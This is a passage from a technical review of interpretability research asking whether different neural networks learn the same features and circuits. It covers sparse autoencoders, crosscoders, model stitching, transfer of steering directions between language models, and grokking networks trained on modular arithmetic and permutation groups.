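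McCann also concludes that the fitted rotations are statistically indistinguishable from random ones, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's SAE results. When McCann trained a separate SAE on each copy, the decoder directions matched across copies with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 before any rotation. If the copies' coordinates were randomly rotated, their decoder directions should be too, and the best match among about 4,000 random directions in 512 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity below 0.2.

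One possible explanation is that the SAEs all started from the same random directions and training moved many of those directions very little. Paulo and Belrose describe a similar problem with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Its developers told them that every SAE started from the same seed, and Paulo and Belrose think this probably explains why another team could match features between adjacent layers so well. Anyone comparing decoder directions should start each SAE from a different seed.

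In a blog post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann says the account would be false if a rotation failed to improve reconstruction between two models with more than 10 billion parameters. This test is easy to pass because lining up the main directions of variation would probably improve reconstruction even if the features didn't correspond. A prediction about when individual features fire would be more informative.

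The relation between two networks may not be a rotation. A rotation preserves every distance between activations, but one network could stretch some directions relative to the other if its later layers undo the stretching. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a linear autoencoder, a very simple network, the training procedure determines whether distances agree between runs. Several of the theory's predictions failed on trained networks that don't meet its assumptions, so it isn't clear when it is safe to assume that two language models differ only by a rotation.

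Researchers can also compare features without fitting a rotation. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, first paired features by their activations. They then checked whether features that are close together in one model have partners that are close together in the other. Rotating either model's feature space doesn't change how close its features are to each other. They report high similarity between the middle layers of several pairs of models, using randomly paired features as a baseline.

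However, Lan and colleagues kept only pairs of features whose most strongly activating tokens shared at least one word, and removed features that respond mainly to punctuation and spaces. This filtering raised the scores considerably. The result therefore applies to features that already look alike, and is little evidence of how many features have a counterpart.

### One feature list for two networks

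Instead of matching two lists afterwards, researchers can train a single list on both networks. A crosscoder runs both networks on the same input and combines their activations, a and b, to compute one set of feature activations z. Each feature i has a separate decoder direction for each network, d_i^A and d_i^B, so it doesn't matter whether the networks share coordinates or even have the same number of dimensions. The original version minimises

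‖a − â‖² + ‖b − b̂‖² + λ Σ z_i (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖)

where â and b̂ are the reconstructions and λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. If a feature's two decoder directions have similar lengths, researchers count it as shared. If one length is close to zero, they count the feature as exclusive to the other network.

A universal SAE is stricter in one respect, because it computes the feature activations from one network at a time and has to reconstruct every network's activations from them. It therefore has to be able to detect the feature in whichever network it is given, whereas a crosscoder feature can be active because of something in A alone.

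Both methods remove the separate matching step, but their results still depend on the seed because researchers train the list from a random start. Joint training also makes the method more likely to find shared features, since an entry in a short list is more useful if it helps to reconstruct two networks instead of one.

### Shared features that look exclusive

The original crosscoder can also make the opposite error and classify a feature as exclusive to one network when both have it. The formula shows two ways this can happen.

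The first affects features that are weaker in one network. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in A and 0.2 in B, and its activation is 1. For a network where the true strength is s, training sets the crosscoder's decoder length x to minimise (s − x)² + λx. The minimum is at x = s − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, the length is 0.8 for A and 0 for B, so the feature appears exclusive to A even though B has it at a fifth of the strength.

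The second problem can affect features that are equally strong in both networks. The penalty for one entry with two decoder directions is z(‖d^A‖ + ‖d^B‖). The total penalty for two separate entries, one for each network, is z‖d^A‖ + z‖d^B‖, which is the same. The penalty therefore doesn't favor one shared entry, and the crosscoder may list the feature twice, once as exclusive to A and once as exclusive to B.

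These errors matter most when researchers compare a language model before and after further training, because they often look first at the exclusive features to find out what the model has learned.

One fix is to replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active features, as in a TopK SAE. This removes the pressure to shrink a weak decoder direction to zero, and a feature split into two entries counts twice toward the limit. Researchers can also check a supposedly exclusive feature after training by measuring whether its activation predicts what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct in the other network. In the example above, B's reconstruction would be off by 0.2, the missing strength, whenever the feature was active. This check misses split features, because the second entry accounts for B's activations. To find those, researchers need to look for pairs of exclusive features that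 are active on the same inputs.

### Universal Circuits

Crosscoders and universal SAEs usually compare one layer of each network, so they can show that two networks share a feature but not that both networks compute it in the same way. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) extends this comparison to circuits with a method called Universal Circuits.

A Universal Circuit starts from cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the output of a block of neurons from the block's input, so it approximates the computation instead of just describing its result. In the cross-layer version, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. Researchers can then trace how features affect each other through the network. A Universal Circuit trains these features on two networks together and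 also requires them to preserve the networks' final outputs.

Thasarathan and colleagues applied this to pairs of large image models. For each class of image, such as "rabbit", they extracted a circuit from each model and kept only the features that appeared in both circuits. A few hundred shared features usually gave 89–98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other features were available to both models but belonged to only one model's circuit. Two models can therefore represent the same concept but give it different weight in a decision, and comparing features alone would miss this difference.

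This is closer to the standard for circuits in *Zoom In* than any match between single layers. But the accuracy figure measures faithfulness to the full circuits, which are made of jointly trained features, so it doesn't show how much of the overlap comes from training the features together. Repeating the analysis with one network's weights randomised would give a null baseline.

### Are neurons already good enough?

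All these methods assume that researchers need a learned list of features because neurons are too hard to interpret. Cammarata, who rejects the superposition account of the car circuit in InceptionV1, disputes this for language models too. Neurons in many current models can have different functions when their activation is positive and when it is negative, so he treats each sign as a separate "neuron pole". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function and about 7% more have two related ones.

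He thinks the apparently unrelated functions of many neurons grew out of an earlier function. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it an arbitrary mixture.

Tigges and colleagues provide more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. When they ablated the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those blocks for each token, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a second model distinguished passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test. In a harder, more informative test, activations simulated from the descriptions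 repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating a neuron.

Matching is simpler if individual neurons are usable units. There is no SAE, so its random seed can't limit the agreement between networks. There is also no rotation to fit, because the network applies its activation function to each neuron separately, and only reordering the neurons is sure to leave the output unchanged. A model that has had further training keeps its original neuron numbering. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses this to compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and reports that the comparison helps an auditor find hidden behaviours.

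The first objection is the number of neurons involved. Under the same 2.9% limit, inneratom-ai found that the number needed for each token rises twentyfold from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, reaching about 286,000, even though the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. Even if every neuron were easy to describe, a circuit could still involve far too many to match by hand. inneratom-ai also points out that the 92.2% figure excludes a block of neurons that is always active. Counting that block, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 8%.

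testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that the findings may depend on the texts used, and suggests trying gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. This matters for comparisons too, since two neurons can agree on ordinary text and differ on unusual inputs.

A neuron can also be easy to interpret and still have no counterpart. When Gurnee and colleagues compared copies of GPT-2 and Pythia trained from different seeds, only 1–4% of neurons passed their test for universality. Cammarata's finding that smaller networks have broader neurons implies that matches between models of different sizes will be imperfect. Best match could handle this, but one-to-one assignment could not. The residual stream has no neurons of its own, so researchers would still need to compare directions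 to match what it carries.

The evidence for interpretable neurons comes mostly from newer models than the ones Gurnee and colleagues compared. Someone could repeat their test on a newer architecture trained from several seeds, using the same null baseline and treating positive and negative activations separately. If many more neurons passed, researchers could often skip the SAE. If few passed, even though each neuron was easy to describe, networks would seem to distribute the same computation across their neurons differently, and matching would still depend on groups of neurons or learned features.

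## Can a match be tested by moving a part into the other network?

Two components can respond to exactly the same inputs but play different roles in their circuits. For example, a neuron in network A and a neuron in network B might both fire only on the word "not", with a correlation of 1 between their activations. A's neuron could still raise the scores of negative words while B's lowers them.

Even within one model, the direction that best detects a property may not be the best one for changing the model's output. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared two uses of a direction in three language models: probing, which uses the direction to detect whether a property is present, and steering, which adds it to the model's activations to change the output. The best probe for truthfulness had only 21–64% of the steering effect of a simpler direction,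 the difference between the average activations on true and false answers.

A causal test is to take a part of A, convert it with a fitted map, put it into B and see whether it does the predicted job. The result can differ from what a comparison of activations suggests. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) converted one language model's activations on a question into activations for another model. For three pairs of models, the converted activations were closest to those for the right question out of 20 in 45–50% of cases, compared with 5% by chance. Inserting them into the second model as it generated text detectably changed the output in only one pair. With 30 trials per pair, the test could have missed a small effect in the other two.

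### Model stitching

The oldest version of this test moves half a network at once:

1. Train A and B separately, then freeze their weights.
2. Cut both networks after layer ℓ. Keep the first layers of A and the last layers of B.
3. Put a small connecting layer s between them. It is usually a linear map plus a constant, because a more powerful layer could learn the task by itself.
4. Train only s, so that the combined network does the task as well as possible.
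5. Measure the combined network's error on new examples and subtract B's own error.

In symbols,

stitching penalty = error(B_{>ℓ} ∘ s ∘ A_{≤ℓ}) − error(B)

where the input passes through A's first layers, then s, then B's last layers. A penalty near zero means that B's last layers can work with what A's first layers compute.

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 and found that some early layers of a network trained on photographs of places could replace those of AlexNet. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) turned it into a general way to compare networks in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*. When they stitched image networks that differed only in their seeds and training samples, the error rose by at most 3 percentage points, whichever layer they joined them at. When one network was trained with labels and the other without, it rose by at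 most 5 points. Replacing the first layers of a network trained on 10,000 images with those of a network trained on 25,000 improved it.

Bansal and colleagues also used an untrained network as A to check that the connecting layer wasn't doing the task itself. The penalty was high, especially for later cuts. They concluded that networks trained in the same way learn essentially the same internal representations.

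### Colour patches and random noise

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that stitching can succeed between networks that represent very different information. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale and another to recognise plain patches of colour. They then fed colour patches through the first layers of the colour network, a connecting layer and the last layers of the digit network. The combined network was 100% accurate wherever they joined the two, compared with 99% for the digit network on digits. The patches contained no digits, so the two networks could not have been using the same information.

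High accuracy doesn't require the first network. Smith and colleagues replaced its activations with random noise clustered around one centre per class. When they fed this noise into the later layers of a network trained on ImageNet, accuracy was 97–100%, compared with 76% for the same network on real photographs. They also cut a digit-recognition network in two and rejoined the halves with a connecting layer trained to make the network label every digit as the next one up. This also worked, especially in the later layers.

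In all these cases, the activations entering the connecting layer already fall into separate clusters. A linear map can send each cluster to a region that B's last layers assign to some class, regardless of what made the clusters separate. An untrained network doesn't produce such clusters, which is probably why Bansal and colleagues' control did not reveal the problem.

A low stitching penalty is only weak evidence that A and B work in the same way, because the penalty is likely to be low even if they don't. A high penalty is also hard to interpret, because the representations may differ or training may have failed to find a good connecting layer.

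### Fitting the connecting layer without the task

One safeguard is to not train the connecting layer on task performance. In direct matching, researchers instead fit the layer to make A's converted activations as close as possible to B's own activations on the same input. They then measure how well the combined network performs the task.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared the two methods by checking whether each layer of a network was rated more similar to itself than to any other layer in that network, as it should be. Direct matching passed this check for every layer, but a connecting layer trained on the task passed for only 64% of layers in one type of image network and 24% in another. They argue that training on the task produces activations that are unlike any B normally receives but happen to give the right answers.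 *Model Stitching*, a 2023 paper, had already found it surprisingly easy to stitch distant layers together, but suggested that networks might retain more detail than researchers had assumed.

Even with direct matching, a linear map can learn to translate A's colour clusters into B's shape clusters if the task images contain both a shape and a colour that reveal the answer. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a way to prevent this. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until A's activations at the cut are almost the same as for the original image. They then fit the connecting layer on these artificial images, using B's own responses to them as the target.

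Suppose A recognises cats only by a coloured pixel added to every cat photograph. The artificial image will contain the pixel but no cat. B detects the cats themselves and responds to the artificial image as it would to noise, so the connecting layer learns to turn A's "cat" activations into B's response to noise. The layer then fails on real photographs of cats. If A and B rely on the same properties, B responds to the artificial image much as it does to the original, and the connecting layer still works.

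Athanasiadis and colleagues tested this with a network that relied on such pixels. Under ordinary stitching, including direct matching, its deep layers appeared highly compatible with those of a normal network, but agreement quickly fell to chance with the artificial images. Networks that differed only by seed remained much more compatible. The researchers point out that there is no independent measure of true similarity to check these scores against, and they tested only image classifiers. Language models would be harder to test this way because researchers can't adjust a token gradually, the way they can adjust a pixel.

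### Moving directions between language models

Work on language models has mostly moved single directions rather than half a network. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted linear maps to match activations directly between smaller and larger models of the same family. When GPT-2 medium's later layers received converted activations from GPT-2 small, they predicted text about as well as GPT-2 small but less well than GPT-2 medium. Directions that make Gemma 2 answer in another language also transferred between two sizes of the model, but worked well for some languages and poorly for others. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, likewise steered large models with directions from small ones.

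A change in behaviour is not enough to show that a transfer worked, because any large push can change what a model does. In a 2026 study by Syed, a direction carried across four model families did change behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, describe this result and report a larger experiment with better controls. They used 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and moved directions between all 110 ordered pairs. Their measure is

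recovery = (effect of the carried direction − effect of none) / (effect of B's own direction − effect of none)

For example, B might refuse 2% of harmless requests normally, 80% when steered with its own refusal direction and 44% when steered with A's. B's own direction then adds 78 percentage points and A's adds 42, so recovery is 42/78, or 54%.

The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. A second direction, for correctness, picks out right answers in two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and ARC. Recovery depended heavily on the prompts used to fit the map:

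| Map fitted on | Refusal | TruthfulQA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 77% | 16% |
| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 102% | 98% | 88% |
| Task prompts only | 101% | 99% | 87% |
| Mathematics problems only | 2% | 15% | −66% |
| Ordinary questions, but carrying a random direction | 0% | −3% | −149% |

Negative figures mean the model did worse at choosing answers with the direction than without it. For refusal, the task prompts were harmful and harmless requests, and adding 16 of each to the ordinary questions was enough to reach 102%.

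Armstrong and colleagues regard the transfer of refusal as evidence that the two models' mechanisms correspond. I think the figures above 100% are much weaker evidence than they look. Suppose researchers fit the map by least squares on harmful and harmless requests, and some linear function of A's activations equals 1 for every harmful request and 0 for every harmless one. Least squares makes the errors average zero within each group, so the map sends A's average for harmful requests exactly to B's, and does the same for harmless ones. The difference between A's averages then becomes the difference between B's averages, which is B's own refusal direction.

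This would happen whatever A used to separate the requests. Even two clusters of random noise would work, as in the stitching experiments. The maps in the study also penalise large weights, so the result is only approximate there. Even so, random directions don't control for this effect, whereas noise clustered by type of request would.

The 54% is better evidence because the map was fitted on ordinary questions, without any examples of how B responds to harmful requests. It still carried over about half of the effect.

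Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, ran a stricter test. For each word, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted one rotation between two models' directions on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others, across 56 pairs of models from different families. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also make it more inclined to produce "puppy" than "carburetor", so they compared how each rotated direction and the second model's own direction affected other words. The correlation across 2,499 such words was 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in late ones, and about zero when they fitted the rotation on mismatched words.

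This test predicts a whole pattern of effects for words that were not used to fit the map. However, some of the agreement comes from the vectors that the models use to score words at the end. A map based on those vectors alone scored only slightly lower, at 0.68. The gap was much larger 20–33% of the way through the network, where the fitted map scored 0.85–0.86 and the map based on those vectors scored 0.44–0.48. The results from that range are therefore the most informative about the intermediate layers.

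Carrying over a probe may be easier than carrying over a steering direction. When Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps on neutral text, the carried probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. Steering directions kept 44–93% of their effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of the gap comes from the measure, which compresses differences between nearly perfect probes. On a scale without this compression, probes did better in nine comparisons. *VERS* (2026) reports a different pattern for the Qwen3 family. A steering direction from the 1.7-billion-parameter model worked in every larger model tested, up to 235 billion parameters, but a tool for describing the small model's activations in words transferred only partly.

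### Moving part of a circuit

If a direction from A works in B, that is evidence that both models represent the same property and that B's later layers respond to it. It doesn't show that the two models compute the property in the same way. Two models could share a refusal direction even if one recognises harmful requests mainly by their vocabulary and the other by the user's apparent purpose.

A test of a circuit explanation has to check one particular component's effect on another. Chen and colleagues came close to such a test with a feature in GPT-2 small that makes a later attention head attend to the first token, which effectively switches the head off. They inserted the feature into GPT-2 medium and found a head there that it affected in the same way. But it had the opposite effect elsewhere in GPT-2 medium, which they could not explain. That model has more than 200 heads after the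 point where they inserted the feature, so finding one with the right response is weak evidence unless the same search rarely succeeds with random directions.

The IOI explanation allows a more specific prediction because it says that a signal from the S-Inhibition Heads keeps the Name Mover Heads from attending to the repeated name. Researchers could ablate the S-Inhibition Heads in GPT-2 medium and replace their output with the converted output of those in GPT-2 small. If "John" is repeated, GPT-2 medium's Name Mover Heads should attend to "Mary" again. If the signal from GPT-2 small instead comes from a sentence that repeats "Mary", the same heads should switch to "John". Researchers would need to choose the heads in advance and fit the map on text without such sentences, so that the map could not learn the switch from examples.

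Success would support the explanation's account of what the S-Inhibition Heads send and how the Name Mover Heads use it, but would leave open how the S-Inhibition Heads produce the signal. To test that, researchers would have to move the S-Inhibition Heads themselves, with one map to convert GPT-2 medium's activations into a form the heads can use and another to convert their output back. Both maps would need the same safeguards, because either could perform some of the computation that the explanation attributes to the heads.

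## Do small networks trained on the same mathematical task learn the same circuit?

Comparisons between language models are hard to interpret because nobody knows the correct explanation of either model. This is much less of a problem for small networks trained on arithmetic. The task has an exact definition, researchers can test every possible input, and training takes so little compute that they can repeat it hundreds of times. They can also write rival explanations as formulas and calculate how well each one fits.

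Most of this work uses one of two tasks, modular addition or combining rearrangements of a set of objects. For each task, researchers published a detailed explanation that passed their own tests, and others then examined comparable networks and disagreed with it.

### Modular addition as rotation

Modular addition works like a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs, but took about 10,000 passes through the data to learn to add pairs it had not seen. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

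According to their explanation, the network turns addition into rotation:

1. It places each number a on a circle, at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p. Here p is the modulus, and the whole number k is the frequency, which determines how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go around the circle.
2. It combines the two inputs using the identities cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
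3. It gives every possible answer c a score proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), and adds up these scores over several frequencies.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. For example, with p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the right answer is 2:

| Possible answer c | 2 | 1 or 3 | 0 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from k = 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| Score from k = 2 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
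| Total | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 |

The second frequency increases the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60, because different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers. Using several frequencies matters more when p is large. With p = 113 and k = 1, the numbers next to the right answer score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

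The formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Replacing the scores with the formula's values reduced the error. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, and removing all other frequencies slightly improved it. Results were broadly similar for networks with different numbers of layers, prime moduli and amounts of training data.

Networks that differ only in their seed can use different frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains mathematically how a network's random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron learns. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same kind of periodic structure in a very different kind of network, image-generating diffusion models trained on pictures of sums.

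### Clocks and pizzas

Step 2 requires multiplying a number that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this because each head multiplies values computed from the input by weights that also depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. They fixed the attention in some of them so that it always weighted both inputs equally, to see what happens when a network can't use attention to multiply.

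They called the original method the clock algorithm, and found that a network with fixed attention used another one, which they called the pizza algorithm. It also starts by placing a and b on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre of the circle, and the angle of that line gives half the sum. The first factor can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre, so the network has to treat opposite directions as the same. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from neurons that replace negative sums with zero. Since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, the same step also doubles the angle, which turns half the sum into the whole sum. The resulting score is approximately

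|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock algorithm's formula. The first depends on the difference between the inputs, and it is small when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 6 + 6, 4 + 8 and 3 + 9 all have the same answer. With k = 1, the clock algorithm gives that answer a score of 1 each time, while the pizza algorithm gives it 1, 0.5 and 0. A network can compensate by using several frequencies, because numbers that are opposite on one frequency's circle are usually not opposite on another's.

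Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only one circle in each network. As predicted, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The pizza network was 32.8% accurate with one circle and 91.4% with three.

The pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in that network's scores, but the clock formula, though wrong for this network, still accounted for 75%. Even for a perfect pizza network, the best-fitting clock formula would account for 81% of the variance, because the average of |cos| over a full circle is 2/π, the average of cos² is 1/2, and (2/π)² ÷ 1/2 is about 0.81. The 95% that Nanda and colleagues found is too high for a pure pizza network, but it doesn't rule out a partial dependence on a − b.

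Zhong and colleagues classified networks with two measures. Distance irrelevance is the variation in the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference, divided by its overall variation. It was 0.17 in the pizza network and 0.85 in the clock network. Gradient symmetry measures how similarly small changes to a's position and b's position affect the scores. The effects should be the same in a pizza network, because only the midpoint matters. Gradient symmetry was 99% in the pizza network and 33% in the clock network.

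They then varied how much of the normal attention a network kept, from none to all. Networks with little attention tended to use the pizza algorithm, with a fairly abrupt change to the clock as attention increased. In wider networks, the change happened at a higher level of attention. Some networks in between may combine the two algorithms, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas.

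These results describe only part of what the networks learned. Only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers, and 6–12% of those with two to four layers, met the study's strict criterion for circular embeddings. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most analysis of those networks to future work.

### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

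In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are two implementations of a single algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that share a remainder form a set called a coset, and the answer is the one number in both cosets.

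A neuron can detect a coset if its frequency divides the modulus. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, a neuron that computes cos(2π × 11a/66) responds identically to all multiples of 6. The modulus 67 is prime, so it has no such cosets, but a neuron with frequency 11 still responds almost identically to nearby multiples of 6. Its value is 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6 and 0.98 at 12. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. In their account, the neurons of each frequency narrow the answer down to an approximate coset, and the output layer picks the number that is in all of these approximate cosets.

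This leads to a prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that if the m frequencies are random and have equal weight, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than a share δ of its own score, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

where n is the modulus. For an even chance of a lead of at least a tenth, this requires four frequencies when n = 113 and only eight when n = 10,000. In clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

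They trained networks with one to four layers and many training settings. In the first layer, they could replace almost every neuron with a single-frequency wave without reducing accuracy. When the modulus was 66, the networks tended to learn frequencies that gave exact cosets, which fits the comparison with the theorem.

Networks with a single hidden layer and no trained embedding are the one large exception. They learn all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies instead of a handful. Adding either a second layer or a trained embedding removes the difference, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

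The account is also less specific about later layers, since its only claim there is that neurons respond to combinations of approximate cosets. Such combinations can describe almost any pattern, so this claim would be hard to refute. The predictions about the first layer and the number of frequencies are much better tests of the account.

### The geometry of the activations

McCracken and colleagues allow the clock and pizza to be different implementations. Seven months later, some of the same researchers argued that even the implementations are nearly the same. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, studied all the neurons that share a frequency as a group. They looked at the sums entering the neurons, before negative values become zero, and modelled each sum as

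cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ shift the two waves. They prove that if φ equals ψ in every neuron, the group's activity forms a flat disc whose points are the sums of the two inputs' positions on the circle. This is the pizza arrangement. If the shifts are independent, the activity forms a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. In neither case does it form the single circle that a clock would produce if attention had already done the multiplication.

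They first applied this to the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues published. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in a group's activity, and the points formed a disc. In a network without attention that received the two inputs side by side, the points formed a torus.

They then examined 703 trained networks (703 of each type, according to the appendix) and recorded the pair of inputs that excited each neuron most. Equal shifts put this pair on the line a = b. In transformers with either kind of attention, most neurons were on or near that line. They compared the resulting patterns using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero if they are identical. It was about 0.02–0.03 between the two kinds of transformer and 0.17–0.21 between either kind and the side-by-side network, though the values differ slightly between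 the main text and the appendix. They also counted the holes in the activity patterns for 100 seeds of each type with one to three layers, and again found little difference between the transformers.

This is good evidence that normal attention does much less of the multiplication than the clock account implies. It is weaker evidence against the explanation by Nanda and colleagues, who attributed the multiplication to attention and the neuron layer together and found cos w(a + b) in the neurons' outputs. Their explanation is compatible with a disc in the sums entering the neurons.

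The study's appendix also shows that the two kinds of transformer are not identical. Some neurons in networks with normal attention already contain a term that depends on a + b, which partial multiplication would produce. The distance between the two kinds on the gradient symmetry measure was 0.78. The appendix calls this a very strong difference but still concludes that the two kinds are "very close to each other under all metrics".

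The three studies reach different verdicts partly because they compare different things:

| Study | What it compares | Verdict on clocks and pizzas |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | How the output scores depend on the two inputs | Different algorithms |
| McCracken and colleagues | Which sets of inputs the neurons respond to | One abstract algorithm, implemented differently |
| Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues | The shape of the activity entering the neurons | Nearly the same implementation |

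The choice of level affects what an explanation can predict. Predicting which sums a network will get wrong after losing one of its circles requires knowing how strongly its scores depend on a − b, which the shared abstract algorithm doesn't specify. A factual disagreement also remains whichever level is chosen. Zhong and colleagues treat dependence on a − b as what distinguishes pizza networks from clock networks, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues find it in clock networks too. In the latter group's data, networks with normal attention vary widely on both of the original measures, so sorting them into two kinds was probably too simple.

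### Multiplication and discrete logarithms

Two networks can also appear to use different algorithms because researchers describe them in the wrong terms. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that networks trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies about equally, whereas those trained on addition use only a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the multiplication networks only appear to use all frequencies because frequency was measured with the numbers in their usual order.

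Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, starting from the zeroth power. Every nonzero number therefore has a discrete logarithm, which is the exponent of 3 that produces it. To multiply 2 by 6, a network can add their logarithms, 2 and 3, and look up the fifth power of 3, which is 5. This is correct because 12 leaves remainder 5 when divided by 7. When the numbers are ordered by their logarithms, the multiplication network also uses only a few frequencies, and its neurons fall into clear groups. The circuits for addition and multiplication then look very similar.

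The 2024 paper reported weak evidence for this. A transformer that had already learned multiplication learned addition faster, as one would expect if the two tasks differ mainly in how the network labels its inputs.

### Combining rearrangements

The second dispute is about the matrix method that Chughtai and colleagues proposed for combining two rearrangements. Their main example uses the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects. The network receives two of these, a and b, and has to output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing b and then a.

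A representation assigns a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the rearrangements. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c a score equal to the trace of the matrix for abc⁻¹. The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, and c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c. If c is the correct answer, abc⁻¹ changes nothing, and its matrix has the largest possible trace. Modular addition is a special case in which each number corresponds to a rotation. The trace of a rotation by angle θ is 2 cos θ, which gives the clock's formula.

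Chughtai and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this. In their main network, traces from two representations accounted for 85% of the variance in the output scores, and keeping only that part reduced the error by 70%. They could recover the product matrices from the neurons' activity. Removing the product for the more important representation raised the error from almost zero to 7.55, above the 4.79 from random guessing. They found similar results for seven groups of operations, in two architectures with four seeds each.

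Chughtai and colleagues' explanation seems to have been incomplete. In the neurons for the main representation, the product of the matrices accounted for only 11% of the variance in activity, while the two inputs taken separately accounted for 77%. The researchers thought the rest was a by-product of how such neurons multiply, but they did not explain in detail how the neurons computed the product.

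Chughtai and colleagues found only weak universality because networks with different seeds learned different representations. For reasons they couldn't explain, one four-dimensional representation appeared much more often over 50 seeds than another with the same dimension, even though the rarer one performs better for the same total size of weights.

### The coset account

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up with 128 networks for five objects and 100 for six, and came to a different conclusion. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for a simple one-dimensional representation that records whether a rearrangement uses an odd or even number of swaps. In their account, each neuron helps check one fact about the answer, such as whether it moves object 1 to position 5.

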